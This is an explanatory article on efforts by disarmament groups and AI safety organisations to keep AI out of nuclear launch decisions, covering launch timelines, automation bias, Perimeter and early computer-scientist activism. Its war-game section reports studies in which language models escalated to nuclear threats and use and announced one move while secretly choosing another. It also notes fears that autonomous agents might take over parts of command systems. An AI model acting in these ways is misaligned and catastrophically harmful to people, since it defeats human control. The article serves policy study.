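# Nuclear disarmament groups, AI safety organisations and the effort to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions

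## What does it mean to keep a human in control of a nuclear launch?

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons has a system of sensors, networks, procedures and people for detecting an attack and ordering or withholding nuclear use. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. States have begun to add artificial intelligence to these systems, and since 2023 several campaign groups have pressed for laws and treaties that would keep it from deciding on a launch. Some of these groups have worked against nuclear weapons for decades, while others were set up to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI and took up nuclear weapons later. They all demand that a human stay in control. How much this requires depends on what happens in the half hour between a missile's launch and its arrival, and on what the human can see in that time.

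The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, which accumulated over decades without a single design. The system must ensure that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without that order, two requirements that are in tension. Only the president has the authority to order a launch. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs no agreement from Congress or the military, and that neither can overrule the order.

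### One warning, minute by minute

If Russia launched intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, they would take about thirty minutes to arrive. Bruce Blair, a disarmament specialist at Princeton who had once served as a missile launch officer (The Japan Times, 2017), worked out what the American side would do in that time. The times below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

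About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot plumes. It sends the data to warning teams at several command centres, including NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes exercises and real incidents in which no adviser joined the call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

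At about minute nine, that commander has roughly sixty seconds to describe the threat, set out the possible responses and their consequences, and recommend one. Most of the options come from plans the military prepared in advance. A military aide carries them in a briefcase, the "football", with a one-page graphic of the main choices. The president then has until about minute seventeen to decide.

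Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight only between minutes ten and fifteen. American practice is to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official name for this rule, "dual phenomenology". On Blair's schedule, the conference starts on satellite data, and radar confirmation arrives after the president has heard the options and is considering them.

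At minute seventeen the president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out and proves their identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". By minute twenty the war room has sent the launch order. The order is shorter than a tweet and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and codes that prove the order is genuine. Launch crews compare those last codes with ones in their safes. By minute twenty-two they have sent the launch signals, and American ICBMs leave their silos over the next five minutes. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. The first Russian warheads land between minutes twenty-seven and thirty.

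Estimates of the president's thinking time differ. Blair's schedule allows seven minutes, though he had earlier written of six or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing as short as thirty seconds. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, estimates two to three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, after subtracting the time needed to judge whether the attack is real and to launch the American missiles. No one has run the procedure against a real attack, so these figures are all estimates. They also assume missiles fired from Russian soil. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time.

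The rush comes from launch on warning, a posture that American officials prefer to call "launch under attack", in which a state keeps the option of retaliating after it detects an attack and before the attack lands. Silos are fixed targets, so missiles that stay in them may not survive. Blair argued that in practice the procedure pushes presidents to fire, and he quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". Critics of the posture point to the false warnings of the Cold War and say that a president who could not fire quickly would have to wait for better information. Its defenders, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, answer that the president can always choose to wait, that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal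 for an all-out attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a compromise, "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation at once but delays its execution until a set hour.

That dispute predates modern AI, and it is directly relevant to how AI would affect the system. A president could question an AI tool's output over an afternoon but would have little chance to do so in seven minutes.

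### Where AI could enter

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Older programs follow rules that people wrote, but newer machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, so even their designers cannot always explain an output. Generative systems such as chatbots can also produce fluent text that is false.

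In February 2025 thirty nuclear and AI specialists met in Washington to examine the system function by function. The Federation of American Scientists hosted the workshop, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, and published the results as *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) adds examples from early warning. The possible uses are set out below against Blair's schedule.

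| Stage | Minutes after launch | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1–4 | Tell real missiles from false tracks; spot a faulty sensor |
| Data fusion | 4–15 | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment |
| Option planning | In advance, and 9–17 | Draft or rank strike plans; predict the adversary's next move |
| Communications | 17–22 | Check identities and signals; help forces operate when normal links fail |
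| Execution | 20–27 | Set targets and release weapons, on a person's order or without one |

Some of this could make a mistaken launch less likely. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Software could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when an alarm comes from broken equipment. But whether a launch is an attack is partly a political question, and Agahi doubts that a program good at detecting missiles would have enough context about the surrounding crisis to answer it.

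The specialists at the workshop worried least about maintenance and logistics. They also considered early warning a lower-stakes use, at least where rule-based software merges streams of data. Planning, targeting and decision support seemed riskier to them because the stakes are higher, oversight is harder and there is little real data on nuclear war to learn from. The Institute for Security and Technology is more worried about warning. Its *Separating the hype from reality* lists strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting as the three areas where the Institute expects both the most AI and the most risk. The workshop's reasoning partly supports this view, since its presenters were most at ease with outputs that people can check without time pressure, and an attack warning has to be checked within minutes.

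How far the United States has brought AI into its nuclear systems is only partly public. The workshop's participants understood that rule-based AI already helps to combine early-warning data, but they could not tell whether anyone was considering generative AI. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued. By September, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Much of the existing nuclear equipment is too old to run such tools, but it is being replaced. The Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernising NC3 to cost $154 billion from 2025 through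 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. The workshop's participants saw the replacement as an opportunity, because the designers of the new system could still decide which parts to keep AI out of.

### In, on and out of the loop

The terms usually used to describe human control come from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the action. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces this term to a 2012 US Defense Department definition. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and the person can only step in to stop it, and *out of the loop* when no one can intervene.

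With a human in the loop, no missile leaves its silo until the president has chosen an option and read out the code. With a human on the loop, the missiles would launch at minute twenty unless the president cancelled the launch. With no human in the loop, a satellite's signal could trigger the launch directly. Hardly anyone in the American debate defends this last arrangement, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that some analysts have pushed for delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems.

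Most of the practical argument concerns *decision support*, a milder arrangement in which software filters data, assesses threats or proposes options while a person keeps the formal decision. Decision support leaves a human in the loop, so requiring one resolves less of the argument than it seems to.

If the same warning arrives with such software in place, a program labels the plumes as missiles at minute one. By minute four, another program has combined that label with intelligence reports and displayed a confidence figure, and the duty officers, who have no time to redo the calculation, report "high" confidence. By minute nine, a planning tool has ranked the possible responses, and the commander of Strategic Command recommends the top one. The president picks it and reads the code from the card. A person makes every decision that the 2012 definition covers, but the president sees only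 one account of the attack, one estimate of its certainty and one short list of options, all produced by software, and has seven minutes to question them.

People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement or contrary evidence, which is known as *automation bias*. The Federation of American Scientists points to a considerable literature on people who follow machine instructions despite obvious reasons not to. The bias may get worse over time, because people lose skills when they leave the work to a machine. Operators who distrust the software may instead ignore a correct analysis.

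Something close to the imagined case happened outside the nuclear chain in the spring of 2026. During the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN investigation that revealed the episode using four anonymous sources. The military prepared to intercept the ship but called the operation off when officials found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo for the analyst who used it, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that aircraft were already in the air, and that it is not known exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error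 was discovered. Humans were in the loop throughout and caught the mistake, which counts in favour of human control, but they had more time than a president would have between minutes ten and seventeen.

For this reason, many campaigners want more than a human in the loop. They ask for *meaningful human control*, which means that the person has the information, time and authority to make a real decision. The term has no agreed legal definition, and Russia has opposed its use in international agreements for that reason. Most nuclear-armed states have pledged some form of human control over nuclear use, but the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for the AI tools that inform the decision. Cortino and Murphy point out that no legal framework requires those states to keep a human in the loop.

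### The treaties and the campaigners

Two treaties shape how the campaigners think about nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. All its members commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017 forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

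Disarmament groups want to eliminate nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a worldwide coalition, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for helping to bring about the TPNW. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that helped to start ICAN, won the same prize in 1985. Global Zero, which Blair co-founded, also seeks abolition. From this point of view, requiring a human to order a launch is a modest safeguard, because a human can also start a nuclear war.

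Arms control groups try to limit nuclear weapons and make their use less likely, whether or not they also hope for abolition. The Arms Control Association, a membership organisation in Washington, promotes public support for arms control policies. Its magazine published *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), which calls for agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and it works to reduce the number and spread of nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which published Agahi's article, is another arms control group. These groups tend to work on the details of the existing system, such as warning times and lines of authority.

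AI safety organisations, two of the best known being the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, aim to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including harm from losing control of it. They see a nuclear launch as one of several ways a powerful and unreliable system could do irreversible damage, so the nuclear arsenal itself need not be their main concern. At the workshop the Future of Life Institute funded, some participants feared that autonomous AI agents might take over parts of the command system. Others worried more about officers believing whatever the screen showed them.

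## Why did nuclear disarmament groups back limits on AI in launch decisions?

The older nuclear groups had warned about accidental war for decades before AI became an issue, and much of what they say about AI extends that warning. They give four main reasons for keeping AI out of launch decisions. People have caught false alarms that machines raised. Faster and more persuasive software would leave leaders with less time and less inclination to think for themselves. AI that finds hidden weapons could tempt a state to strike first. And language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave unpredictably.

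The groups weigh these reasons differently and want different things. ICAN's executive director, Melissa Parke, wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023, shortly after the first international summit on AI safety, that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons was a necessary first step. She then asked every government to join the TPNW. *Nuclear Weapons and AI*, by the physicians' federation IPPNW, calls handing nuclear control to autonomous AI "irresponsible madness" and asks all nine nuclear-armed states not to integrate AI into command and control. The Council for a Livable World, an American group that lobbies Congress, asked for much less. In May 2023 it endorsed a bill to require a human in the launch process, which it presented as writing existing Pentagon policy into law.

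The Arms Control Association asks for more than that, though its proposals would let states keep their weapons for now. Its executive director, Kimball, gave the longest list of risks in a July 2026 speech to Nobel laureates near Rome. In that speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he asked for a commitment to human control, technical barriers inside the command systems and a move away from prompt retaliation.

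### The false alarm of 1983

Like almost everyone in this debate, Parke cites Stanislav Petrov as an example of a human who caught a machine's mistake. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet network of early-warning satellites. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner only three weeks before. The computer reported that an American Minuteman missile was on its way, and then reported four more. According to Russia Matters, a website on Russian affairs, Petrov had ten minutes to judge whether the alarm was real. He correctly decided that it was false.

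He later gave his reasons, which Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* summarises. He expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, so five missiles made no sense. He distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. He was also unusually well placed to doubt the computer, because he was a software engineer who, according to Russia Matters, spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs.

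The popular story that Petrov's silence prevented a war probably overstates his role. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he chose not to report the warning, but the computer passed such alarms up the chain automatically, and Petrov told the next command centre that this one was false. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, ending with the General Staff. The Soviet Union had also built its forces to retaliate after warheads exploded on its territory, so a confirmed warning would most likely have led to a preliminary alert order, not a launch. Still, Petrov could not know what his superiors would do, and it took courage to contradict the computer.

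The Petrov case supports a narrower conclusion about machines than the one campaigners draw from it. A computer raised a false alarm, and a person rejected it using knowledge the computer lacked. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argued in War on the Rocks, a national security website, that AI often lacks the contextual understanding Petrov relied on. But a programmer could build two of his reasons into software that compares the number of missiles with the number expected in a real attack and checks the radar. The early-warning tools that Agahi describes do something similar.

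Petrov had reason to distrust the satellites because he had worked on the programs himself. A duty officer using a machine-learning system may have no such basis for doubt. Parke calls the opacity of these systems the "black box problem", and the events of 1983 are better evidence for her concern than for a general faith in human judgement.

One case cannot establish how often people get such decisions right, and there is evidence that people reason badly about nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which common psychological biases raised support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons accepted their use more readily as projected deaths of American soldiers rose. The groups do not claim that people are dependable. IPPNW attributes the world's survival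 so far to luck, and Kimball concedes that the handful of people who can order a launch may behave irrationally. They argue that a person provides one more chance to catch an error, which a state loses if it hands the decision to a machine.

### Speed and trust in the screen

Parke argues that AI will shorten the time for deciding on a launch even if states use it only in sensors and targeting. IPPNW similarly expects machine learning to speed up warfare and leave leaders less time. It is not obvious why, since software does not change a missile's flight time, and a program that recognised a launch sooner would give the president more time to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz, who review the arguments on both sides, list better warning among the possible benefits of automation. AI may process the data more efficiently and so more accurately, though this helps less against an adversary whose small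 arsenal generates little data.

The groups seem to have worried that armed forces might use the minutes AI saved them to act sooner. Kimball notes that AI appeals to the military because it allows faster operations, and he fears that this speed would weaken human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them. A fast machine can also do damage before anyone steps in, and the damage from a nuclear strike could not be undone. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes before the market recovered.

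The evidence for automation bias is better, though most of it comes from outside nuclear command. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroboration. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers they had seen corroborating signs that did not exist. Parke cites the psychologist John Hawley, who concluded in 2017 that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and intervening when they should.

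Less is known about how people in the military work with AI. Samotin (2026), who ran a survey experiment on automation bias with 236 West Point cadets, describes the evidence as limited.

The groups propose different limits in response. Kimball would let AI assist with early warning as long as the software stays physically disconnected from launch authority, but he would bar it from selecting nuclear targets. IPPNW would keep AI out of command and control altogether, which avoids the bias but also gives up any help AI might offer in preventing a false alarm. IPPNW does not discuss this drawback.

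### Hidden submarines and shared networks

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that a country can strike back with weapons that survive an attack. States therefore hide part of their arsenal, above all in submarines. If AI could search enough satellite and sensor data to find these weapons and track them continuously, their owner might fear losing them all at once. Parke thinks governments would then deploy their nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, before an enemy could disable them. Kimball adds that governments might strike first in a crisis or build larger arsenals to be safe.

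Nobody has shown that AI can make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines can no longer hide. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with specialists, treats this as a possible future capability. But a government would act on what it believed about its submarines, so a rival's exaggerated claim could be nearly as dangerous as a real breakthrough.

Kimball's other concern is "entanglement", the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems. The Pentagon plans to integrate the networks that control the two. If an enemy attacked such a network to disrupt conventional operations, the United States might mistake this for an attack on its nuclear arsenal and respond accordingly. Faulty settings in software written for conventional weapons could also affect nuclear ones. Kimball's later editorial for the Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that autonomous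 weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. It says that India made such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan, though no nuclear retaliation followed.

A rule that only a human may order a launch does little about any of this, because a president could still decide to fire first if the submarines no longer seemed safe. That helps explain why Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter a nuclear attack.

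### Language models in war games

Kimball says language models can behave in ways nobody programmed, and that nuclear operations cannot tolerate "computer hallucinations". Parke's 2023 article does not discuss chatbots specifically. The experiments that people now cite on this point came later.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulations where a single model controlled eight invented countries. On each of 14 turns, the model chose actions for every country from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack). All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they tended to build up their armed forces even when unprovoked.

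Nuclear attacks were rare in these simulations. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and attacks made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept in a much simplified world, and developers have since replaced all five models several times.

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, used newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

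Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Three games ended with a model reaching all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and the other two resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

The effect of time pressure matters most for a launch decision. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other details in the story, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The rules also favoured aggression, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to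 the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost all of them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by asking for single decisions with no score to win. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 multiple-choice scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers. They put every question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

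In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. When the researchers repeated an escalation question with the options in a new order, a typical model's five answers all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

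ChinaTalk calls AI systems in war games "more trigger-happy than humans". Jensen and colleagues mention one earlier US–China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne had people play the same game as the models, and the rate of nuclear use varies enormously between designs.

The evidence better supports Kimball's narrower claim that the models are unpredictable. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the danger is more likely to come from using them for advice. A planning tool might rank the president's options differently if an officer ran it a second time, and nobody would have time to do that.

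### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union automated part of its launch system in the 1980s, and some people who knew the system thought it made war less likely. It was named Perimeter, though many call it Dead Hand. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates its entry into service to 1985. In 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off forty minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote in the New York Times that the launches had been a rehearsal of Perimeter.

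Once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect any nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and found that the communications link to the country's leaders was dead, it passed launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker. Command missiles would then fly high above the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving ICBMs. Blair described the final launch as automatic, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous, because a person in the bunker held the authority to launch. They think it may still be active in some form.

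WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Soviet sources said Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might launch too early in a crisis. If retaliation was certain even after Moscow's destruction, a leader with a doubtful warning could wait. This is a serious answer to the groups' complaint about speed, because it relieves the pressure on leaders to decide in the minutes between warning and impact.

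The drawback is that the system must never misread its sensors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that Perimeter had safeguards and was less automatic than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. But it warns that such a system could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust. An accidental explosion during a communications failure, for example, would produce much the same readings as an attack that had killed the leadership.

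In August 2019 two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a counterpart for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles were cutting the time for a response, and that a Cold War command system might not let the president decide and send orders in time. Parke and Kimball also start from the shortage of time, but they would reduce the pressure to decide quickly. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a machine that could respond when the president could not.

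The proposal won little support. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, wrote two months later that the reaction had been mostly critical, and that the title had been deliberately provocative to interest readers in the subject. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, wanted an American dead hand to "remain a dead issue". A reply published by CSIS accepted that the diagnosis might be correct but rejected the remedy, noting that even the head of the Pentagon's AI centre was sceptical. Horowitz told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he saw automation bias as an argument against the idea. Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated their case, but Schwartz and Horowitz find that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use.

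If so few people want AI in launch decisions, a ban may seem unnecessary, but that view assumes that governments have nothing to gain from automation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always be a political decision, which may be true today. It cites the lack of training data, and an American law and a statement by the American and Chinese presidents that already favour human control.

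### Would an automated threat work?

Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They argue that when two countries can destroy each other, a nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader could solve this problem by giving the decision to a computer, which would act regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window makes it clear that the other must swerve. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) contrasts Perimeter, whose purpose was to guarantee retaliation, with automation that a state could use to protect a conquest.

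Survey experiments in Britain tested how people respond to an automated nuclear threat compared with an ordinary one. Respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically as soon as warning systems detected a NATO strike. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should take part in such an attack. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers compared with the ordinary one.

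| Respondents | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Expected risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

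The second and third surveys used softer wording that left out the sentence saying a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The members of Parliament also read both versions, in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that these results are mixed. The politicians became more willing to back down, although they did not think a launch was any more likely. They may have felt less sure of their estimate when there was no human to bargain with, or they may have expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily if a machine was involved. Respondents were also told that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to convince others that it was. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public still wanted to defy Putin in either version.

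Even so, this evidence gives campaigners a better argument for a launch limit than the Petrov case does, because it shows an advantage that a reckless government might want. It also exposes a weakness in the limit, since a government that valued the advantage could promise human control in peacetime and switch on an automated system in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz call automating nuclear weapons extremely dangerous and do not recommend it to any state.

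### The appeal of a narrow demand

Some of the groups' statements are as much about what politicians might accept as about the danger. The clearest example is from the Council for a Livable World, whose director, the former congressman John Tierney, said little about how AI might fail. He stressed that the 2023 bill had sponsors from both parties and both chambers of Congress, that it would write existing Pentagon policy into law, and that it followed a recommendation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Members of Congress could accept these arguments without wanting fewer nuclear weapons. Tierney called the bill "commonsense legislation".

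Larger agreements were becoming harder to reach. Kimball told the laureates that New START, the last treaty to cap the American and Russian arsenals, had expired earlier in 2026, and that the NPT's review conference had just failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. In his September editorial for the Arms Control Association, he described the growing consensus on human control of launches as the best the world had for now, though not enough. By his account, nuclear-armed states had removed almost every commitment to disarmament talks from the conference text but were still willing to endorse that principle.

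The groups may also have taken up AI because it brought them an audience, though none of the four gives this as a motive and it is an inference from what they did. Parke saw an "opportunity" in the action governments were already taking on AI, and complained that the British summit, the American executive order and the G7's code of conduct barely touched on nuclear weapons. Her article opens with AI and ends with the TPNW. IPPNW helped to organise the meeting near Rome, and says it went there to argue for abolition as well as a permanent "firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons. The timing also has a simpler explanation, since AI was advancing quickly and armed forces were starting to adopt it.

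### Abolition as the answer

IPPNW sees the spread of AI as a reason to abolish nuclear weapons. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs its board, said in July 2026 that the integration of AI into nuclear systems was well under way, and that "since that process cannot be reversed, we must eliminate nuclear weapons" (*Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons*, Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

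Her premise is open to doubt. The specialists who met in Washington in 2025 thought the designers of the new American command system could still decide which parts to keep AI out of. IPPNW's own demand that the nine nuclear-armed states not integrate AI, and its call for a firewall, also make sense only if governments still have a choice. If governments were unwilling to remove software, it is hard to see why they would agree to give up the weapons it helps control.

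IPPNW could reply that weapons are easier to verify than software. Kimball favours a freeze on missile launchers partly because states could check it with their own remote intelligence. States have no comparable way to see what code a rival's command centre runs. However, this argument would support arms control of any kind, and it does not depend on integration being irreversible.

Parke reaches the same conclusion as Mitchell with a safer argument. She argues that no regulation of new technology can make nuclear weapons acceptable, because their existence is the danger. She therefore opposes spending to modernise the arsenals, even when the stated purpose is to protect them from cyberattack. The Council for a Livable World, by contrast, talks about finding ways to make the weapons safer, and can count a law on human control as a success in its own right.

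## How did computer scientists and AI safety organisations come to work on nuclear weapons?

Physicists were the first scientists to campaign together against a nuclear danger that their own field had created. The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it a few days before his death that April. The eleven signatories, nearly all of them scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they called on scientists to meet and assess the danger.

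Joseph Rotblat, one of the signatories, had left the wartime atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb. He helped organise the meeting, held in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from the village, paid for it. The 22 participants came from both sides of the Cold War, spoke as individuals and talked mostly in private. The Pugwash Conferences became a regular channel between scientists in rival countries, and they shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

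These scientists had influence because they understood the weapons better than most politicians did. In the 1980s some computer scientists realised they were in the same position with the software.

### Computer scientists and "Star Wars"

In October 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, and at Stanford University began discussing nuclear war over a computer message system, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025). The following year they founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on SAGE, a computerised American air-defence system. Members modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of American doctors opposed to nuclear war, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*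 (Finn and DuPont, 2020), which traces CPSR's first decade. They copied the doctors' network of local chapters and their use of professional knowledge to support a moral position.

The members disagreed about how openly to make the moral argument. Lucy Suchman, another founder, often led discussions about whether to say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on what computers could not do, and the group's early public statements mostly followed his approach.

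In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the press nicknamed "Star Wars". The same year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. It spent about a billion dollars on AI and advanced computing over the next decade, and many computer scientists welcomed the money. The planned military uses included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

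CPSR argued that nobody could trust the software for a national missile defence. The program would be enormous, and large programs always contain errors. Engineers normally find errors by using a program, but the first realistic test of this one would be a nuclear war, against an enemy who might attack in a way its designers had not expected. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made a similar argument about AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, could act inappropriately in situations no one had anticipated, and so should not make decisions where a mistake would be devastating.

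The best-known critic was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, who resigned from a Star Wars advisory panel in 1985 and explained his reasons in a series of papers. He did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing, but he thought this project's goals were unattainable. He also complained that the money on offer had dazzled his fellow panel members. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes his own June 1985 article in The Atlantic was the first in a popular magazine to explain the software problem.

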